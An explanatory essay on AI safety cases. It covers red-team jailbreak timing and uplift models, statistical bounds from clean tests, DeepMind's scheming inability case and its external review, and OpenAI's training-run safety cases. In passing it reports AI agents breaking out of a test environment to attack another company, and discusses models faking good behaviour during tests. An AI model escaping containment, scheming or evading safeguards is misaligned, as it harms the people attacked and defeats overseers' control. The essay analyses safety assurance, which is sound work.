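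Such cases can arise partly because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate information. Suppose 40,000 people apply for a loan at all three banks in a region, and all of them would repay it. If the banks used separate programs that each wrongly refused 5% of applicants, and the errors were independent, all three banks would refuse about five people (40,000 × 0.05³). But if the banks all bought the same program and gave it the same data, they would all refuse the same 2,000 people.

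Each bank's error rate is 5% in both situations, and redesigning the program would not change how many banks buy it. An authority could still decide that excluding 2,000 people from credit was a risk to the public interest. It might require the company to help banks identify doubtful refusals and review them by hand. Neither the declaration of conformity nor the cybersecurity certificate would prevent the authority from doing this.

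### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 9, 12 to 15, 26 or 82, or the presumption in Article 42(2). It moved Article 10's rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new article. It also extended Article 11's simplified documentation to companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones.

The rules could change more for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify when providers can disregard parts of Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equal or better protection. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which would include many warehouse robots, out of the AI Act's main procedure. The Commission will instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

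The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, Articles 9 to 15 and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 40 to 43 are in the fifth section, so the presumption in Article 42(2) has applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the credit company has to meet the requirements that the presumption covers.

A further exemption covers systems already on the market. If the company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment unless it significantly changes the design. Deployers are exempt too, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore buy the program in 2029 with a valid cybersecurity certificate even if nobody, including the company, had ever checked it against Articles 9 to 15.

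## From red-team results to a risk claim for frontier models

The AI Act requires providers to judge whether residual risk is acceptable but sets no numerical threshold. Developers of frontier models have to make a similar judgement about misuse, and much of their evidence comes from red-teaming. If testers need six hours to get a forbidden answer out of a model, someone still has to work out how much harm a six-hour obstacle prevents.

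In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to turn red-team results into a risk claim, using a hypothetical developer as the example. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible paths.

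### The claim

Without safeguards, the hypothetical developer's assistant would give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an inability argument. The developer needs to make a control argument, that the safeguards keep people from using the model's abilities for such harm.

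The main claim is that releasing the assistant adds less than a threshold T to the expected harm, which the developer could count in deaths or money per year. It has three supporting claims:

- The assistant can add significantly to the risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- On that route, the added risk stays below T while the safeguards and the developer's policies are in place.
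- The safeguards and policies will stay in place.

A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The first claim rules out danger from better-equipped attackers and other routes. The developer bases it on experts' interpretation of tests of the model's abilities.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards). The developer also fixes known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

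### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Testers then try to get useful answers from the safeguarded assistant. The developer records how long each tester spends and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. The times and scores produce a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they fulfilled in a given time.

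The developer measures account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, a ban only adds time to the tester's total. A second team determines how much by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested.

The result is useful only if the testers are at least as skilled as the novices they represent. The developer hires them for their ability, pays them for successes and lets them buy jailbreaks. The testers own no shares in the company, because shareholders might want the model to pass.

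AISI has made such measurements. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

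Taking six hours to find a jailbreak would barely delay an attacker if the jailbreak kept working, because a serious attempt at large-scale harm may take months. The daily repairs therefore matter more than the difficulty of the first jailbreak. If every jailbreak stopped working within a day, an attacker who worked eight hours a day would spend six of them finding a new one. That would leave two hours a day for the project, which would then take four times as long.

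### The uplift model

The uplift is the extra risk that comes from releasing the assistant. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk in any situation as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* gives the distribution of attempts by the time *t* people spend on them, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. Unlike the vulnerability scores for robots and agents, this formula includes both how often people try and how much damage a successful attempt does.

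The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again without any release, then subtracts:

U = R(safeguarded) − R(none)

Only p changes between the two. (The printed formula for R(none) contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which appears to be a misprint.) The red-team result enters through this equation:

p(safeguarded, s + E) = p(unguarded, s)

If a novice could reach a stage in time s with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards takes extra time E, the novice reaches that stage in s + E. In this model, the safeguards only slow people down, and the risk falls because some give up before reaching the stage.

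In an invented example, 100 novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause £50 million of damage. Eighty of them give up after three months and twenty after a year. Their chances of success are:

| | 3 months | 12 months | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | £14 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 6% | £140 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.2% | 2% | £28 million |

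The last row uses the fourfold delay. A novice who spends 12 months with the safeguarded assistant gets as far as one who spends three months with the unguarded one, so the chance is 2%. Three months with safeguards are equivalent to about three weeks without them, for which the example assumes a chance of 0.2%. The uplift is £28 million minus £14 million, or £14 million a year. If T is £20 million, the developer can release the assistant.

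### Measured and judged inputs

| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team curves, extended beyond the test period | Mostly measured |
| Time lost to account bans | Separate test, adjusted for illegal methods that testers cannot try | Partly measured |
| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Experts' reading of capability tests | Partly measured |
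| Useful requests per day | Experts' reading of capability tests | Partly measured |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Experts | Judged |
| Attempts per year and time spent on each | Experts | Judged |
| Damage per success | Experts | Judged |
| Threshold T | Developer's safety policy | Chosen |

The model also depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but say the developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. If its release also encouraged 50 more novices to try, the damage with the safeguarded assistant would rise to £42 million and the uplift to £28 million. The claim would then be false even though the red team had measured everything correctly.

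A sceptic could object that inputs this uncertain cannot support the conclusion. In the example, the uplift reaches £20 million if there are about 143 attempts a year instead of 100, and nobody can count would-be attackers that accurately. Months of careful red-teaming would then make a guess look more precise than it is. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where a safety case is sensitive to its details.

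They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer who releases an assistant without such a model still makes an assumption about the number of attackers, but nobody else can see it. Once the developer writes down 100 attackers, a critic can calculate that the claim fails at 143 and produce police records that suggest there are 200.

Experts can also express their uncertainty about each input as a distribution. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a Monte Carlo simulation combines these distributions into one for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. It separately estimates the number of attackers, how often each one attempts an attack, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage.

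The reply is a good reason to publish the model, but the conclusion may still be unsupported. If the experts put the number of attempts between 30 and 300, the uplift in the example lies between £4.2 million and £42 million, and the developer cannot support a claim that it is below £20 million. The developer could strengthen the safeguards until even the upper estimate falls below that threshold. Choosing the most pessimistic value for every input also has a drawback, since Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that keep "crying wolf" burden companies unnecessarily.

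### Keeping the claim current

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release and holds it back if the estimated risk exceeds T. It continues red-teaming after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. If it predicts from an evaluation that the risk will exceed T, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. It would be much too long for harm that a novice could cause within days, and they leave that problem unsolved.

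Developers need to renew some of the supporting evidence for each model. For instance, they have to show that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. Clymer and colleagues support this claim partly by arguing that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, but they were writing about the models of early 2025.

In June 2026, the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model came into question. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one, and the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had to disable the model for all customers to comply.

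Access to Fable 5 returned after two weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests.

Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak. In the uplift model, this means R(none) was already about as high as R(safeguarded) for this use, so the jailbreak added little. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials made the same comparison.

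### What a clean test shows

Testers who find nothing have still learned something about the failure rate. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With 300 clean attempts, it is about 1%. The same rule gives the 0.3% in the document assistant example, which had 1,000 clean questions.

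Drug researchers use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. This also matters in red-teaming, because if the program that grades a model's answers detects only half of the harmful ones, 300 apparently clean attempts support a bound of 2%, not 1%.

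*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even if the request has not yet produced one. This gets more information from a small test. The paper then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous requests to the risk at a larger number of requests. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk from the remaining 70%.

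These methods help predict failures when a model is used much more after release than in testing, but they assume that requests after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues say their misuse forecasts cover adversaries who do not adapt.

### Attackers who search, adapt and share

Real attackers break the assumptions behind 3/n, partly because they don't choose methods at random. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports tests of four leading models by FAR.AI, a research non-profit. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks, or about 6%. The published totals imply that 500 attacks built with expert guidance included 385, or 77%. A bound based on the random attacks would therefore have been far too low for expert-guided ones.

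Attackers may also learn from each refusal what to change, so their 301st attempt can have a much better chance of success than their first. If one person publishes a jailbreak, the success rate for everyone who copies it may jump from below 1% to nearly 100% until the developer fixes the weakness.

The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. Suppose their 300 attempts consist of 12 ideas, each worded in 25 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The 300 attempts then count as only 12, and the upper bound is 22%. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem, repeated treatments of the same child. No adverse events occurred, so the data could not show how closely the outcomes were related, and the paper calculates the bound for three assumed levels of correlation. A red team whose attempts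 all failed could do the same.

FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the announcement, finding one would cost more than $14,200. That claim is too strong if $14,200 is what the search cost. Even if all 1,500 attempts were independent and equally promising, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be three in 1,500, or about one success per $4,700 spent. The full $14,200 is also less than half of what a novice in the AISI example might have to spend.

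Clymer and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring how long testers take to succeed instead of counting failures. Their testers can adapt, choose the easiest requests and use jailbreaks that other people have shared. If no tester succeeds, the developer still has to estimate how much longer success would have taken.

### A safety case for the rules between agents

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, July 2026) uses red-teaming, without an outside attacker, to examine the rules under which several AI agents work together. Three agents hold private resources and decide how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short, a rule determines which agents to eliminate. Elimination stands for something like shutting an agent down.

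Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, keeping the task fixed and changing only the rule. The choice of rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 22% of the time when the instructions did not say who would bear the loss, and 81% of the time when they named the poorest agent, with the same payoffs. This is strong evidence that naming that agent caused the increase, because the two versions differed in no other way. Over three rounds, leaving out the name reduced these eliminations much less, because the agents could infer the rule from earlier eliminations.

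Chen presents these results as a safety case for a specific deployment, with a procedure that "certifies" rules. Whether "safety case" and "certifies" are accurate terms depends on the hazards, scope and acceptance criteria.

The safety case covers one hazard, which is that the rule causes the group to collapse or to shift its losses onto an exposed agent. It does not cover who would be harmed, which depends on what the agents do. Shutting down an agent that schedules medicine deliveries could leave a patient without treatment, while shutting down one that sorts holiday photographs would hardly matter. An operator would have to add this link between hazard and harm, and look for other hazards, such as agents that reach their target by doing something dangerous.

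The scope is much better because the claims apply to a measured context and a fixed version of the model, and the operator must repeat the tests after changing the model, the instructions or the rule. Chen's results show why a new model needs new tests. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents lost, but the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% lost. Chen also advises operators to rerun the procedure in their own trial environment rather than rely on the benchmark's figures.

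Under the acceptance criteria, a rule passes if its rates of collapse and exploitation stay below two limits, α(col) and α(exp), but Chen gives no values for them and no method of choosing them. The benchmark's samples are also too small to support strict limits, because Chen ran each combination of model, context and rule only four to six times. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound on the collapse rate of 53% after four runs without a collapse and 39% after six. To show a collapse rate below 1%, an operator would need about 300 runs of the chosen rule without a collapse. The averages across all 228 contexts are far more reliable than the result for any one of them.

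"Safety case" is therefore a fair name for the template, which has places for claims, evidence, reasons the argument might fail, and monitoring. But it is not yet a safety case for any system. The Ministry of Defence definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also uses for AI misuse, requires a safety case to address a given application in a given environment, and Chen provides only a game.

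"Certify" is harder to defend, and "provisionally accept" would be more accurate, because certification in the ISO/IEC sense requires an independent issuer. Under Chen's procedure, the company that runs the agents could choose the limits, carry out the trials and declare its own rule certified.

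## Who checks a safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about eighteen months earlier, in March 2005.

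Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the official review of the loss. He concluded that the accident was avoidable.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

According to Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

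The Nimrod Review blamed the failings of the aircraft's safety case on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The point of writing a safety case is to find out whether an aircraft is safe. People who start from the answer tend to treat each open question as a formality. They will reach a favourable conclusion whether the aircraft is safe or not, so a reader learns nothing new from it.

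Thirty years without a disaster is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 20 aircraft each fly 400 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 240,000 hours, without a fuel fire. By the 3/n rule for clean red-team results, the true rate could still be as high as one fire in 80,000 hours, or one every ten years for this fleet. Even that calculation assumes the aircraft did not age and nobody changed how they were used.

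Haddon-Cave criticised a military culture of "paper safety", in which people produced safety cases as a bureaucratic exercise. He proposed "Risk Cases" instead. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the six qualities he wanted them to have: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A mechanic who knows that a pipe runs hot is more likely to notice that the document leaves this out if it is short and written by colleagues than if it fills several volumes and was written by a contractor.

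The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In a December 2009 statement, he particularly welcomed a new independent airworthiness authority, a new structure of duty holders and a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009). The Defence Secretary also addressed the ministry's relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). But the ministry rejected Risk Cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports.

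QinetiQ's involvement shows that an independent adviser isn't enough. An outsider who shares the authors' assumptions will probably miss the same things.

### The logic of DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme. This is called an inability argument, unlike the argument in the safety case for misuse safeguards.

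The top-level claim was that a model X in a deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Write H for severe harm, S for stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and A for basic situational awareness, meaning the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The argument is then:

- H ⇒ (S and A): a misaligned model needs both abilities to cause severe harm.
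- Not S, or not A: the model lacks at least one of them.
- Therefore not H.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to challenge one of them. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests of the model.

A team of six spent about one day a week for three months examining this argument. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026), praises DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and releasing its tests, but identifies serious gaps, beginning with the first premise. The reviewers argue that a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm. If so, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacked both.

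Showing that the model lacked both stealth and situational awareness would be much harder than showing that it lacked at least one of them. Suppose DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, and the two judgements were independent. From the same test results, it could then be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one ability, but only 81% sure that it lacked both.

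### Assurance 2.0

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the team, had developed with John Rushby. It starts from claims, arguments and evidence, but sets stricter rules for connecting them. The author has to justify each step, for example by explaining why three lower claims together establish a higher one.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific doubts that could undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. In the Nimrod case, a defeater might have been "fuel can leak onto the hot pipe". The author must resolve each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the system.

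To weigh evidence E for a claim C, reviewers compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for this claim, as with the clean penetration test of the hospital's note-taking software. A high ratio means the evidence strongly supports the claim.

Suppose a model fails a test of a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 20% of the time, so failure is 4.75 times as likely without the ability. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 83% sure that the model lacks the ability. But the claim might be about a whole system that gives the model tools and a memory. If the system had the ability, the model on its own might still fail the test 70% of the time. The ratio would then fall to about 1.4, and confidence that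 the system lacks the ability would be only about 58%.

Barrett and colleagues reached a similar result without numbers, because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. The two reviewers who did this work found it a valuable discipline but thought the output was not directly useful.

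### What the reviewers found

The reviewers could not tell exactly what system the safety case covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory, monitoring software and human supervisors. They wrote their own description of the larger system, with eleven components, and observed that DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model.

The scope of the deployment was also unclear. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a research team at DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to supply a definition before they could continue. They chose a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

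The hazards DeepMind described were three kinds of sabotage, involving code, research and decisions. The reviewers considered this a useful start but found no hazard log, no recognised method and no argument that the list was complete. Car engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, but DeepMind had not rated any of these. The reviewers made their own assessment and concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour.

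They also tested a supporting claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. One counterexample was CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Another was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software deployment error, though that loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as written, but it is weaker evidence about scheming because nobody was trying to cause harm or hide it.

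DeepMind itself had listed many defeaters, such as the possibility that its tests were too specific. It called them important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers therefore assumed that DeepMind regarded the defeaters as acceptable residual risks. They found no estimate of how large the risks were and no reason for accepting them. In their view, a safety case with these gaps cannot support a decision to deploy.

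The case was supposed to remain valid for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable limits and a list of events that would require a new assessment, including model updates, sudden gains in capability and wider deployment. They worried about expiry because developers want their products to plan well and understand their surroundings, so ordinary product development could produce abilities that the safety case relies on the model not having.

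The review does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, because the reviewers saw only published material and DeepMind may have kept a hazard log or a fuller system description private. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Those standards would be harsh for exploratory research, but DeepMind could have prevented the confusion by stating the document's purpose.

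DeepMind's part in the review was small. Before the project began, Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified the top-level claim. The reviewers took this to mean that the claim was intentionally broad, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could also comment on a draft near the end, but the paper reports no rebuttal of the findings.

The review also appeared eleven months after the safety case, long after the four months had passed. It took about four person-months of work, which six people working full time could have finished in roughly three weeks. A review before release therefore looks feasible if the developer supplies the documents promptly. Reviewing a case with obvious gaps could take even less time. The reviewers say that, with closer contact, they might have rejected this one early and asked for the missing material before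 continuing.

### The dispute over the term

Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. Feakins and colleagues make a broader complaint about what they call "alignment safety cases". Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because dangerous industries have long used them, but that history is no reason to trust the results if AI developers abandon those industries' techniques.

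Their main objection is that much of the AI work starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because testers have found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A fuller safety case for AI would also cover earlier choices, such as changing the training to limit what a model can do with chemical or biological weapons, and would continue until the developer withdraws the model.

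Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in how AI researchers construct arguments. In one published example, researchers attach evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Without such an argument, test results show little about real attacks, as in the earlier example of forty hacking tasks.

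The criticism about timing fits some of this work better than the rest. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss safety throughout a system's life, and the safeguards safety case includes red-teaming after release. But neither work treats decisions made during training as a main source of evidence.

Heidy Khlaaf, whose distinction between safety and security appears at the start, makes a more political argument with Myers West in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI developers and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", saying that people in AI have redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in ways that remove the substance of the original methods but keep an appearance of rigour. The paper, written for the AI Now Institute, mainly concerns military uses.

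The missing element, according to Khlaaf and Myers West, is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. He suggested that the risk from nuclear power should be no higher than the ordinary risks of daily life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate risks and society should decide which are acceptable. In the safeguards safety case, by contrast, the developer's own policy sets the threshold T. Even a perfect argument that the risk is below T would not answer their objection, because they dispute the developer's right to choose T.

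Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for starting with imperfect methods because mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, while AI is advancing quickly. He wants companies to develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing its problems and improving it. He was writing about commitments to add protections if a model reaches a certain capability, but the same reasoning applies to safety cases. He suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

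Karnofsky's condition, which partly supports the safety engineers, is that people who use this approach must not confuse it with traditional risk management in mature industries. Calling an early draft a "safety case" invites that confusion.

Some AI researchers doubt the whole approach. Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage poor reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing after producing one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, staff should keep trying to refute a safety case, which supports this answer. But the Nimrod team worked for the same ministry, so good guidance doesn't rule out the poor reasoning that Greenblatt fears.

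An incomplete safety case can still improve a decision if its authors look for reasons they might be wrong and publish what they find. DeepMind did this, and reviewers could start from its list of doubts. The Nimrod team spent four years completing its safety case and missed the danger. DeepMind's paper is the more useful model for decision-makers in this respect, but they also need to know that it is incomplete. The safety engineers are right to object when a developer calls an incomplete document a safety case without disclosing that it is incomplete.

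### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before a model is finished. The proposal followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was one reason OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

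OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) OpenAI describes turning this documentation into a true safety case as an "aspirational north star", and admits that the documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This is more candid than calling the documents safety cases, and it meets Karnofsky's condition.

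The proposal also answers part of the complaint about timing, because training is when a model acquires its abilities and habits. The documents would cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process:

1. The training team prepares the safety case.
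2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.

The dissent report directly remedies the Nimrod problem, because its author's job is to doubt the conclusion. It resembles a 2024 suggestion by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise that suggestion because Haddon-Cave designed Risk Cases to replace safety cases. That objection is about the history of Risk Cases, and a second document with the opposing arguments could still be useful.

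According to Bu, OpenAI would also pause runs automatically when nobody responds in time to a priority alert. If a newly found weakness could invalidate a safety case, staff would immediately start a plan to pause the affected runs. The reviewers found that DeepMind's case lacked these re-evaluation triggers. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the safety case and publish its findings after serious incidents.

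However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. If a training run has cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a competitor is close behind, each of them has a reason to accept a weak argument. OpenAI would count safety in senior leaders' performance reviews, which may help, but it would also decide how to score those reviews.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the proposal would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would be far ahead of current practice. OpenAI has since put some of it into effect. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases and slowed its releases to meet stronger requirements. It adds that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are part of the OpenAI organisation.

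### The Commons committee's recommendations

On the same day, a committee of British MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report whose proposals would take the final decision away from the developer. The MPs identify ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of safety evidence before release.

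Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each company uses its own safety thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a law requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, would enforce the law.

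| | OpenAI's proposal | Committee's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before a frontier training run starts or continues | During development and before release |
| Who makes the claim | The training team | The developer |
| Who challenges it | An employee from another team; auditors can check it | Independent evaluators |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | OpenAI's senior leaders, in effect | Ministers, with evidence from the AI Security Institute |
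| Who can stop the work | Any senior reviewer | The regulator |
| What leads to reassessment | A new problem that could invalidate the case | A material change in capabilities, safeguards or use |
| Force | Company policy | Law, if Parliament passes it |

OpenAI's proposal gives more practical detail on training, including who must reply to whom in writing. The committee deals with the questions that a company cannot settle credibly on its own. It leaves ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, as Starr recommended. The regulator it proposes could also compel a developer to cooperate, much as vehicle authorities can refuse to approve a driverless car if its safety case does not convince them.

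Evaluators now depend on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. If a company can choose its evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and decide whether to hire them again, even an honest evaluator may hesitate to reject the company's safety case.

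Legal powers would not make the evaluations more accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. A regulator could force DeepMind to hand over a hazard log, but the regulator's staff would still have to judge whether Gemini's failures on a few tasks are relevant to its use across Google. That would take expertise, and the MPs warn that the government has to recruit and retain people who have it.

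A British regulator would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to copy, no regulator can reliably recall it, so the independent check of such a model has to happen before release.

The committee therefore also wants ministers to pursue an international convention, without delaying safeguards at home. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the Prime Minister has since called for independent experts to assess how well companies manage AI risks. This is one of four safeguards that he hopes countries will agree at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.
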